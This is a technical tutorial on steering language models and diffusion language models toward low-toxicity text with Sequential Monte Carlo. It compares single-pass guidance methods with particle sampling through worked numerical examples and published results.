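# Steering Language Models Toward Low Toxicity with Sequential Monte Carlo

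## Language models, toxicity scores and the target distribution

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of sampling algorithms from computational statistics that can steer a language model's text as it is being generated. The algorithm generates several candidate texts in parallel, weights each by how well it fits a requirement, and periodically replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. Here the requirement is low toxicity, meaning that the finished text should not be rude, abusive or threatening. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) develops a general version for models that generate text from left to right. *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lee, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) develops one for discrete diffusion models, a newer kind that fills in a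 whole text over many steps.

Before running sequential Monte Carlo, we must define a target distribution. It specifies which texts should be generated and how often, and it combines a language model with a toxicity score.

### How the two kinds of model write

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model writes them left to right. Given the tokens so far, a neural network returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, a random draw picks one, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text x with L tokens is the product of the steps:

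p0(x) = p0(x1) · p0(x2 | x1) · … · p0(xL | x1, …, xL−1)

The subscript 0 marks the base model, which is the language model as its developers left it, without steering. Generating a text of L tokens takes L sequential runs of the network. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, stress a second limitation, which matters more for steering. The model never revises a token once it has generated it, and every later token is conditioned on that token.

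A diffusion language model starts with a full-length sequence that has no meaningful content. In the most common version, every position holds a mask symbol. The network reads the whole sequence and returns a probability distribution for each masked position. The sampler fills in some of these positions, and the process repeats until none are masked. The network is trained to restore real texts in which a random share of the tokens has been masked. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, generate 100 tokens in 50 steps, or about two tokens per step, using MDLM, a small public masked diffusion model that appears in several toxicity experiments.

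*Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) briefly describes a form of diffusion that starts from random tokens instead of masks. At each step, the sampler keeps the predictions with low uncertainty and replaces the other tokens with new random ones. DiffusionGemma works this way, and according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it finishes a block of 256 tokens in around 12 passes. This speed can make the text less coherent, because the sampler draws all the tokens in a step independently and may put words next to each other that make sense separately but not together. Autoregressive models still dominate the field, as Google DeepMind acknowledges.

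The practical difference for steering is what an unfinished text looks like. Halfway through, an autoregressive model has written the opening and nothing after it, while a masked diffusion model has filled in some positions and left others masked. Both generate text over many steps, and steering can intervene at each step.

The product above gives the exact probability of any text under an autoregressive model. A diffusion model can generate the same text by filling in the blanks in many different orders, and p0(x) is the total probability over all of them. This makes p0(x) hard to compute for a given text, even though sampling a text is easy. The definitions below hold for both kinds of model.

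### Steering with the weights unchanged

Further training can make a model less toxic, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings supply the reward. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, tends to make the output less varied, and ties the model to a single reward. Steering at inference time leaves the base model's weights unchanged and changes only how tokens are drawn, so switching it off restores the original model. Steering toward a different property doesn't require retraining the base model either, but generating each text takes more computation.

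Steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but many steering methods train an additional network. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of their diffusion model on labelled comments to supply the steering signal, and Zhao and colleagues trained an auxiliary network to evaluate unfinished text.

### What a toxicity classifier returns

A toxicity classifier is a separate model that takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for more toxic text. Its makers train it on comments that human annotators labelled. In the comment data that Lee and colleagues use, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its annotators labelled it toxic.

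The best-known tool for scoring toxicity is Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. SMC experiments tend to use small open classifiers instead, which researchers can run on their own machines. This is convenient when the sampler has to call the classifier repeatedly for every candidate.

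Steering toward low toxicity needs a score that goes up as the text gets better, so flip the classifier's output around:

φ(x) = 1 − (toxicity score of x)

This φ(x) is the constraint score. It is near 1 for harmless text and near 0 for highly toxic text. Most published toxicity experiments steer toward toxic text as a test, using the same mathematics with the toxicity score itself as φ.

### The target distribution

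The target distribution multiplies the base model's probability by the constraint score, raised to a power:

target(x) = p0(x) · φ(x)^α / Z

The first factor keeps the output close to what the base model would have written anyway. Without it the best "text" would be whatever string the classifier happens to score highest, which might well be gibberish. The second factor makes toxic texts rarer. The exponent α, the target strength, sets how much rarer. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

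Z = Σ p0(x) · φ(x)^α, summed over every possible text x

A four-text example shows the whole calculation. Suppose a text has only two parts, a first token and an ending. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the base model. Each has two equally likely endings, so each of the four texts has probability 0.25. The endings of A are a gamble: one gives a spotless text with φ = 1.0, the other a nasty one with φ = 0.2. Both endings of B give something mildly rude, with φ = 0.6. At α = 4 the sums are:

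| Text | p0 | φ | φ^4 | p0 · φ^4 | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0000 | 0.2500 | 0.7931 |
| A, bad ending | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |
| B, first ending | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1296 | 0.0324 | 0.1028 |
| B, second ending | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1296 | 0.0324 | 0.1028 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 0.3152 | 1.0000 |

The target probability of starting with A is (0.2500 + 0.0004) / 0.3152, or about 0.794. The mean constraint score under the target is

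(0.2500 × 1.0 + 0.0004 × 0.2 + 0.0648 × 0.6) / 0.3152 ≈ 0.917

where 0.0648 is the two B rows together. Under the base model the mean is 0.6. A sampler that does its job on this problem should start with A about 79% of the time and average 0.917, so the example works as a test with a known answer.

Z can be computed in one line for four texts, but computing it for a real model is infeasible in practice. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, and a block holds 256 of them, so the sum for a single block would run over 262,144^256 texts, a number with 1,388 digits. As Zhao and colleagues point out, every prompt also has its own Z, so a value computed for one prompt couldn't be reused for another.

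Comparing two texts does not require Z, because it cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities, leaving only p0 and φ. Z is also the average of φ(x)^α over texts that the base model writes, so averaging φ(x)^α over a batch of those texts gives an estimate of Z. The estimate's accuracy depends on how common high-scoring texts are. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025), where the aim is toxic text, the classifier flags only 0.8% of the unsteered MDLM's output, so a batch of 100 texts has a 45% chance of containing no flagged text.

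Rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, generates a complete text, keeps it with probability φ(x)^α, and otherwise discards it and starts over. The texts it keeps follow the target distribution exactly, and getting one takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the average of φ(x)^α over the base model's texts. This is about 3.2 attempts in the example above. With MDLM, it takes an average of 125 attempts to get a text flagged as toxic. For texts not flagged as toxic, Z is 0.992, so the first attempt nearly always passes. Acceptance can be much rarer under a demanding soft target. If the base model's typical text had φ = 0.6, then at α = 10 a typical attempt would be kept with probability 0.006.

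### Hard cut-offs and soft scores

Instead of using a graded score, one could forbid every text whose toxicity is above some cut-off. In the formula, φ is then 1 for permitted texts and 0 for the others. The target strength has no effect, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power. The target is the base model's distribution with the forbidden texts removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues treat both this kind of target and the graded kind.

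Unlike a soft score, a hard cut-off guarantees that no text scores above a given limit. With the soft score, the nasty text in the example still has a probability of 0.0013 at α = 4, and no finite α brings it to zero. For somebody who must never publish a text above the limit, the hard cut-off is the right target, or at least a necessary final check.

The hard target depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In the example, a threshold of φ = 0.59 leaves three texts with probability 1/3 each, so the first token is A one time in three. At 0.61, only one text remains and the first token is always A. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective commonly set such thresholds ad hoc, study by study. A hard target also treats a text just below the threshold exactly like a death threat, so a sampler gets no signal of partial progress, whereas the soft target changes smoothly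 with φ.

### What the target strength does

When α = 1 and φ(x) is the probability that text x is non-toxic, p0(x) · φ(x) is the probability of writing x and of x being non-toxic. Z is then the overall probability of a non-toxic text. By Bayes' rule, dividing by Z gives the probability of x given that it is non-toxic, which Lee and colleagues call the exact conditional distribution. This requirement is fairly mild, since a text with φ = 0.5 keeps half of its original weight relative to one with φ = 1.

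Values of α above 1 favor high-scoring texts more strongly. For two texts that the base model finds equally likely, the ratio of target probabilities is the ratio of their scores to the power α. A text with φ = 0.9 is 1.8 times as likely as one with φ = 0.5 at α = 1, and about 357 times as likely at α = 10. If φ were the share of readers who find a text acceptable, then for a whole number α, φ^α would be the chance that α readers picked at random all find it acceptable.

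Values between 0 and 1 relax the constraint and leave more of the base model's variety in place, and at α = 0 the constraint is gone. Here is the example across the range:

| α | Probability of A | Mean φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.917 |
| 8 | 0.967 | 0.987 |

The mean score rises with α, as expected, but the probability of A first dips below one half and then climbs. A power below 1 flattens the scores, so A's one excellent ending gains little over B's mediocre ones, while its bad ending still counts against it. A power above 1 rewards A for having a single excellent ending. At α = 1, only the average score matters, and A and B have the same average. The strength therefore affects which openings are worth choosing as well as how strict the sampler is.

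Zhao and colleagues connect the choice of a power of φ, rather than some other increasing function, to a standard reinforcement learning objective that rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the base model. If the reward is log φ and the penalty is 1/α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), the optimal distribution is exactly p0(x) · φ(x)^α / Z. No other distribution therefore reaches the same average of log φ while staying closer to the base model. A larger α weakens the penalty and so allows more drift.

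Papers use several names for α. Lee and colleagues call it the SMC temperature, which is confusing because a higher temperature means looser output in ordinary text generation but stricter output here. Zhao and colleagues write the factor as exp(β·r(x)), and Yadala Chanchu and colleagues write it as exp(λ·r(x)), where r is a reward. When the reward is log φ, exp(λ · log φ) equals φ^λ, so their λ is the α used here. They set it to 10 in their main toxicity comparison.

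The effect of α depends on the classifier. If a second classifier always returned the square of the first one's φ, it would rank every text the same way, but α = 1 with the second would give the same target as α = 2 with the first. The Bayesian reading of α = 1 also requires φ to be a true probability, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's score does not track prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators.

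### A constraint on the whole text, a choice at every step

The classifier scores a finished text, but the language model generates its first token before there is a finished text to score. For example, "What a load of" can end in "laundry" or in a profanity.

There is an exact rule for the first token under the target. Take the base model's probability for the token and multiply it by the average of φ^α over everything the base model might write after it. In the example at α = 4:

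- A: 0.5 × (1.0000 + 0.0016) / 2 = 0.2504
- B: 0.5 × (0.1296 + 0.1296) / 2 = 0.0648

The two numbers add up to 0.3152, which is Z again, and A's share is 0.794 as before. The same rule applies to the ending, so after A the good ending has probability 1.0000 / 1.0016, or 0.998. A sampler with access to these averages could therefore draw exactly from the target one token at a time, in one pass, with nothing to correct afterwards.

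The sampler cannot compute these averages exactly. Each is a sum over all possible continuations, which is intractable for the same reason as Z, and the sampler needs one for every candidate token at every step. Zhao and colleagues call the target "non-causal" because the right probability for the next token depends on text that does not exist yet. Diffusion models have the same problem. Lee and colleagues prove that the target probability of a partly masked text is proportional to its base probability times the average of φ^α over all the ways of filling in the masked tokens.

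Every practical method estimates the look-ahead. Guidance uses the estimate at each step to extend a single sequence, while SMC extends several candidates and weights them to correct for errors in the estimate.

In the example, the target favors A over B by nearly four to one, even though the endings of each have an average φ of 0.6. Comparing the first tokens by the average toxicity of the text that follows would therefore miss the difference. A is the better opening only because a later choice can still avoid its bad ending. A sampler that picks A and then stops steering produces the φ = 0.2 text half the time, and its average score is 0.6, the same as with no steering.

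## Single-pass guidance and where it misses the target

Guidance is the simplest way to use an estimate of how a text will turn out. At each step the sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by a score for the text that would result. It rescales the products so that they add up to 1, draws a token and moves on. There is only one text, and the sampler never goes back over it. Most methods fit this template, where ∝ means "proportional to":

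guided(next token | prefix) ∝ p0(next token | prefix) · ψ(prefix + next token)^β

The prefix score ψ estimates the constraint score of the finished text from the prefix, which is the text so far. The guidance strength β sets how much weight that estimate gets, and setting β = 0 recovers the base model. The methods differ mostly in how they obtain ψ.

### Four methods for left-to-right models

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier on unfinished text. They cut each labelled text at every possible point and give every piece the label of the whole. The classifier therefore learns to predict how a text will end, which may differ a lot from how it reads so far. Its output serves as ψ, with β fixed at 1. Yang and Klein tested poetry, topic and formality, not toxicity. When the model had to finish a rhyming couplet in the right metre, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, against 21% for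 a model fine-tuned on the task. (The same kind of classifier can also steer a particle sampler.)

Running a classifier on every entry of the vocabulary is expensive. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get around this with a small language model that can write in two modes, toxic and non-toxic. One pass in each mode gives two probabilities for every candidate token, and Bayes' rule turns them into a score. If both modes are equally likely beforehand:

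ψ = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

Here "text" includes the candidate token. Krause and colleagues use strengths above 1 and add two heuristics, normalizing the log-probabilities by the length of the text and deleting candidates with a low ψ. They always take the most probable token instead of sampling, so each prompt gives only one text.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one language model on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), and multiply by the ratio of their predictions:

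guided(next token) ∝ p0(next token) · [P_expert(next token) / P_anti-expert(next token)]^β

They set β to 2. Before applying the ratio, they keep only the base model's most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, so that the experts cannot promote an implausible word.

If the expert and anti-expert were exactly the non-toxic and toxic parts of the base model's own distribution, then by Bayes' rule this ratio would be proportional to the odds of being non-toxic, ψ/(1 − ψ), rather than to the probability ψ. A last token that brings the score to 0.9 has odds of 9, and one that brings it to 0.5 has odds of 1. At β = 1, DExperts would favor the first token by 9 to 1, while the target at α = 1 favors it by 1.8 to 1.

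The oldest of the four works on the inside of the network. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leave the token probabilities alone and shift H, the network's stored representation of the text so far. A small classifier reads the hidden state, and the sampler computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in H that most increases the log-probability of the wanted attribute. It then takes a step that way:

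ΔH ← ΔH + step size · gradient / |gradient|^γ

The exponent γ controls how much the rule evens out differences in gradient size. The method, PPLM, repeats the update 3 to 10 times for every token. Without further constraints, these updates soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize divergence from the unmodified model and draw each token from a weighted geometric mean of the modified and unmodified probabilities. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so PPLM's settings do not translate into an α.

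### Detoxification results from the GPT-2 years

Most of the well-known detoxification results for these methods come from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and are now dated. Dathathri and colleagues got mixed results with PPLM. On prompts optimized to provoke racist output, it cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two, from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

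In tests by Krause and colleagues, human raters scored toxicity from 1 to 3. Plain GPT-2 averaged 1.45, and two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13, with no loss in rated language quality. GeDi was also much faster than PPLM, taking 0.095 seconds per token compared with 3.1.

Liu and colleagues compared all three methods that had been applied to toxicity. For each non-toxic prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded whether Perspective API rated at least one of them toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

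| Method | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM barely reduced toxicity in this comparison, though Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of their 10,000 prompts because it was slow. DExperts appears to work well, but its developers ran the comparison, and both the comments it was trained on and the classifier that scored the results came from Jigsaw. When people compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. A small difference is partly to be expected, since most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway.

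Later work has moved to newer models and to questions other than average toxicity. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, steers LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct toward individual users' tastes. The open classifier Detoxify scores the 20 most probable next tokens in six categories, such as insults and threats. The sampler then lowers each token's log-probability according to how much the user dislikes each category.

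Coroi measured the distance between the toxicity scores of the generated text and those of a response the same user had accepted. Three versions of the method reduced this distance by 15% to 21%, and perplexity rose by at most about 0.2. Matching a user's taste more closely is not quite the same as lowering toxicity. The method also takes less account than FUDGE of how the text will continue, because Detoxify scores the unfinished text as it stands.

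### Guidance in diffusion models

The other development is guidance for diffusion language models, where the sampler has to choose tokens for many positions at once. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules. In classifier guidance, the sampler replaces the token at one position in the current sequence with a candidate and uses a classifier to compute ψ for the result. It then multiplies the base model's probability for the candidate by ψ^β.

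Doing this exactly takes one classifier call for every combination of position and vocabulary entry, or about 3 million calls per step with 100 positions and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Schiff and colleagues instead compute the slope of the classifier's log-score once and extrapolate in a straight line to all the candidates. This needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the true score may not follow a straight line between one word and another.

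Classifier-free guidance replaces the classifier with a conditional model, meaning a version of the language model that has learned to generate text with the wanted attribute:

guided(token) ∝ p0(token) · [p_conditional(token) / p0(token)]^β

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals ψ after adding the token divided by ψ before it, so this follows the same template. At β = 1 the base model cancels and the sampler uses only the conditional model. Papers use different scales for guidance strength. For example, *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) writes the exponent as 1 + γ, so γ = 0 there is β = 1 here.

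Zhou and Van de Cruys object to using one fixed guidance strength. They use reinforcement learning to train a controller that chooses among 13 values of γ during generation. On keyword, sentiment and length control, it balanced control and quality better than fixed values did. However, the controller optimizes a task reward, so the texts need not follow p0(x) · φ(x)^α.

Both rules from Schiff and colleagues treat positions within a step as independent. If the sampler fills in two words at once that are individually harmless but form an insult together, neither word's score reflects the combination.

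### Why strength 1 is exact

Suppose that ψ is perfect, so that for any prefix it equals the average of φ over everything the base model might write next. Averaging over whole continuations gives the same result as first averaging within each next token and then across the next tokens. The products p0(next token | prefix) · ψ(prefix + next token) therefore add up to ψ(prefix), and the guided probability is

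guided(next token | prefix) = p0(next token | prefix) · ψ(prefix + next token) / ψ(prefix)

Now multiply these probabilities over all the tokens of a text x. Every ψ in the middle appears once on top and once underneath, and cancels. What remains is the ψ of the finished text, which is φ(x), and the ψ of the empty text, which is the average of φ over everything the base model writes, or Z:

guided(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / Z

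This is the target distribution at α = 1, so guidance with a perfect prefix classifier and β = 1 samples from it exactly. Lee and colleagues prove the same for diffusion models if the starting state carries no information about the attribute. A fully masked text meets that condition.

In practice, prefix scores are estimates. In the two-token example from the previous section, the average φ is 0.6 after both A and B. If the classifier returned 0.5 for A, guidance at β = 1 would choose A with probability 0.455 instead of 0.5. The mean φ would then drop from 0.733 to 0.721 even with perfect scores for the endings, because later steps cannot change the first token.

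Such errors are likely, because ψ is an average over the base model's own continuations, while GeDi and DExperts learn from comments that people wrote. A comment that starts with "You people" may well be more toxic than the base model's continuation of the same words. GeDi's length normalization moves the score further from a real probability.

Token shortlists cause another kind of error. Yang and Klein score only the 200 most probable tokens, and they cite this, along with the imperfect classifier, as a reason FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute. A token outside the shortlist has probability zero under guidance, even if it is the only polite way to continue. Reweighting the results afterwards cannot correct this, because texts that use the excluded token were never generated.

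### The average of a power and the power of an average

At strengths other than 1, guidance misses the target even with perfect scores and the full vocabulary. The cause lies in the result on partly masked texts mentioned in the previous section, which is Proposition 3.2 of Lee and colleagues. To derive it, start with finished texts x0 drawn from the target, and mask them step by step as in the training of a diffusion model. The probability of a partly masked text xt is then

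target(xt) ∝ Σ P(xt | x0) · p0(x0) · φ(x0)^α, summed over every finished text x0

By Bayes' rule, P(xt | x0) · p0(x0) equals p0(xt) · P(x0 | xt), where p0(xt) is the probability of xt when the finished texts come from the base model. This factor does not depend on x0, so it can move in front of the sum:

target(xt) ∝ p0(xt) · [average of φ(x0)^α over the ways of completing xt]

To generate from the target, the sampler has to run the masking backwards. The correct rate of moving from state x to state y is the base model's rate times the ratio of these averages at y and at x. Guidance uses a different ratio:

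- correct: (average of φ^α at y) / (average of φ^α at x)
- guidance: [(average of φ at y) / (average of φ at x)]^β

Single-pass guidance matches the target when α = β = 1. Otherwise, it averages first and then applies the power, whereas the target requires applying the power before averaging. FUDGE would have the same problem if it had a strength setting. Yang and Klein note that such a setting would be easy to add but would depart from their Bayesian formula, and they leave it out.

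The two-token example makes the difference visible at strength 4. After A, the average of φ^4 is (1.0000 + 0.0016)/2 = 0.5008, but the fourth power of the average is 0.6^4 = 0.1296. After B, both are 0.1296. Guidance therefore gives A and B equal weight and leaves A at 0.5, where the target has 0.794. The last token causes no trouble, because the text is then complete and there is nothing to average. After A, guidance picks the good ending with probability 0.998, as it should. The mean φ is

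0.5 × 0.9987 + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.799

against 0.917 for the target. More strength does not close the gap:

| Strength (α = β) | Mean φ, target | Mean φ, guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.676 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.799 |
| 8 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

However high β goes, guidance starts with B half the time and then gets 0.6, so it can never average more than 0.8.

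When α is above 1, the average of the power is at least as large as the power of the average, with equality only when all continuations score the same. Guidance therefore undervalues openings whose continuations vary widely in score, relative to openings whose continuations are reliably mediocre. When α is below 1, the bias reverses, which is why guidance is slightly ahead in the first row.

The same bias is more pronounced with a hard cut-off, which makes the target the same at every α, so β = 1 is always the right choice. With the cut-off at 0.59, guidance at β = 4 would start with A only 6% of the time, compared with one time in three under the target.

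The sampler computes the missing information one step too late. When it rescales the endings, the products p0 · φ^4 add up to 0.5008 after A and 0.1296 after B. The ratio of these sums, about 3.9, is the factor by which the target favors A over B. Guidance divides by the sum and then discards it, whereas SMC can keep it as part of a particle's weight.

### How large the error gets

Lee and colleagues measured the error on problems small enough to compute the target exactly. They specified p0 and φ explicitly, so none of the error came from a learned network. For each setting, they made 30 targets with different combinations of p0, φ and α, and drew 50,000 samples in 100 steps with each method. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the samples from the target, which is 0 for a perfect match. For comparison, guidance at strength 4 in the two-token example has a divergence of 0.185,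 using natural logarithms.

| Positions | Possible values per position | SMC | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.725 | 6.690 |
| 2 | 200 | 5.948 | 12.906 |

SMC has lower divergence than guidance in every row. With two positions and 10 values each, its divergence is about a sixth of guidance's. Its advantage in the row with 3 values is less clear than it looks, because SMC's standard deviation there is 0.179, five times the mean. One bad failure among the 30 targets would be enough to produce that.

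Both methods do poorly in the last row. Two positions with 200 values each make 40,000 possible sequences, and 50,000 samples are too few to cover them. Even an exact sampler would miss many sequences, and missed sequences raise this divergence sharply. The 5.9 and 12.9 therefore reflect both the method's error and the shortage of samples. They are weak evidence of how either method would do on real text, where the number of possible sequences is far larger. Judging that requires Lee and colleagues' text experiments, which use learned networks.

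He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solve the guided process exactly for one and two tokens, assuming a perfect network and infinitely small steps. With one token, guidance also reaches the target at every strength above 1. The guided rates are all wrong by the same factor, so the process runs at the wrong speed but still ends at the target. This fits the small divergences in the first row above.

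With two tokens, guidance misses. He and colleagues' formula becomes easier to read when rewritten in terms of φ:

guided(x1, x2) ∝ target(x1, x2) · [1/c(x1) + 1/d(x2)]

Here c(x1) is the average of φ^α divided by the α-th power of the average of φ, both over the texts whose first token is x1, and d(x2) is the same ratio over the texts whose second token is x2. These ratios are the discrepancy from Proposition 3.2, computed once for each token that the sampler might fill in first.

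Applied to the two-token example at strength 4, with the four endings as four different tokens, the formula gives A a probability of 0.709 and yields a mean φ of 0.883, which is better than the 0.799 of left-to-right guidance but still short of 0.917. The improvement comes from the cases where the diffusion model fills in the ending first, which the guided process does about 71% of the time. The ending alone determines the score, so in those cases there is no average to get wrong. This would rarely help with real text, because one word in the middle of a long passage seldom determines how toxic the whole passage will be.

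Strong guidance also brings a numerical problem. He and colleagues prove that the guided process approaches its final distribution at a rate that grows exponentially with the guidance strength, so at high strength nearly all the change happens in a short stretch of the run. In their experiments with 50 steps, the measured convergence matched the theory at low strengths but flattened or got worse at high ones. They suspect that the steps were too coarse for such a sudden transition. If so, increasing the strength adds numerical error to the bias, and a sampler would need more or better-placed steps to avoid that error.

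## Running the particle sampler step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo maintains a set of candidate texts, called particles, and uses the sums that guidance discards as their weights. It builds on importance sampling, an older and simpler method that weights only finished texts.

### Importance sampling on finished texts

Importance sampling draws N complete texts from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that is easy to sample from. It then gives each text an importance weight:

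w(x) = p0(x) · φ(x)^α / q(x)

The numerator is the target probability without the constant Z. A text gets a large weight if it is more probable under the target than under the proposal. To return a single text, the sampler draws one of the N with probability proportional to its weight.

If the base model is the proposal, p0 cancels and the weight is φ(x)^α. Suppose four draws happen to produce each text in the two-token example once. At α = 4, the weights are 1.0000, 0.0016, 0.1296 and 0.1296, and their average is 0.3152, which is Z. Sampling in proportion to these weights reproduces the target probabilities exactly. Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring text, would return the good ending of A every time.

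One text holds most of the weight here. The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. Here it is 1.2608² / 1.0336, or about 1.54. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, interpret ESS as an equivalent number of unweighted samples, so the four weighted draws are equivalent to about 1.5 unweighted draws from the target.

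Longer texts make the problem much worse, because the weights of their parts multiply. If a text had ten independent parts, each like the example, the ESS in a large batch would be about 38% of N after one part and about 0.007% after ten, so a single text could dominate a batch of 10,000. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result of this kind, that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and proposal.

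Importance sampling also wastes computation. If a text opens with a slur, the sampler still generates all the remaining tokens before the weight has any effect.

### Weighting and resampling unfinished texts

SMC updates the weights while the texts are still growing. For this it needs a twist function, which is another name for the prefix score ψ from the previous section. Each time a particle gains a token, the sampler multiplies its weight by an incremental weight:

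incremental weight = [p0(new token | prefix) / q(new token | prefix)] · [ψ(prefix + new token) / ψ(prefix)]^α

The first factor corrects for drawing the token from q instead of the base model. The second is above 1 if the new token raises the estimated score and below 1 if it lowers it. For the empty prefix, ψ is 1. At the last token, the real score φ(x) replaces the estimate in the numerator. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula with a single function in place of ψ^α.

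The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start N particles, each consisting of the prompt alone, with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token drawn from q.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by its incremental weight.
4. Compute the ESS.
5. If the ESS is below a threshold, such as N/2, resample: draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Replace the old set with these copies and give each copy the average of the old weights.
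6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every particle is finished.
7. Return one text, drawn with probability proportional to the final weights.

In resampling, a particle with twice the average weight gets two copies on average, and one with a tenth of the average usually disappears. The sampler then uses its computation to extend the openings that still look good. Copies start out identical but soon differ because each draws its own next token.

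Giving each copy the average weight leaves the total unchanged, so the average of the final weights still estimates Z. Some implementations, such as the one in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), reset the weights to 1/N instead. To estimate Z, they must store the average weight before each reset.

For a diffusion model, the particle is a partly masked sequence and step 2 is a denoising step. The rest is the same.

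The prefix scores affect the result only through resampling, where their effect is large because they determine which particles survive. Without resampling, they cancel in the product of the incremental weights, as in the previous section's proof, leaving the importance-sampling weight.

Leaving out the division by ψ(prefix) changes the target. The blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* shows this in a simple program that makes a small children's-story model write sad stories. The base model is the proposal, and the program resamples after every token with weights exp(η · sadness of the text so far). Earlier weights are never divided out, so the target favors stories that are sad throughout. The post chooses this target deliberately, but a toxicity sampler built the same way would penalize a harmless sentence that looked rude halfway through.

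### Four particles in the two-token example

Now take guidance at strength 4 as the proposal. It draws A or B with probability 0.5 each. After A it draws the good ending with probability 0.9984, and after B it draws either ending with probability 0.5. The prefix score is 0.6 after both first tokens, so the first incremental weight is the same for every particle:

(0.5 / 0.5) · (0.6 / 1)^4 = 0.1296

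The second incremental weight separates them:

- A, good ending: (0.5 / 0.9984) · (1.0 / 0.6)^4 ≈ 3.864
- A, bad ending: (0.5 / 0.0015974) · (0.2 / 0.6)^4 ≈ 3.864
- B, either ending: (0.5 / 0.5) · (0.6 / 0.6)^4 = 1

Every path through A ends with weight 0.1296 × 3.864 ≈ 0.5008, and every path through B ends with weight 0.1296. Guidance discards these two sums.

The toxic text and the clean text have the same weight because the weight corrects for the proposal rather than measuring toxicity. Once a text has started with A, guidance already draws the toxic ending as rarely as the target requires, so the weight only needs to correct the choice of A. With this proposal, picking the particle with the highest weight would not reliably pick the least toxic text.

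Suppose that two of four particles start with A and two with B:

- Average weight: (2 × 0.5008 + 2 × 0.1296) / 4 = 0.3152, which equals Z
- ESS: 1.2608² / (2 × 0.5008² + 2 × 0.1296²) ≈ 2.97

A final draw would return a text starting with A with probability 1.0016 / 1.2608, or 0.794, which matches the target. The ESS is nearly twice as large as it was when the base model was the proposal, even though both batches contain four texts.

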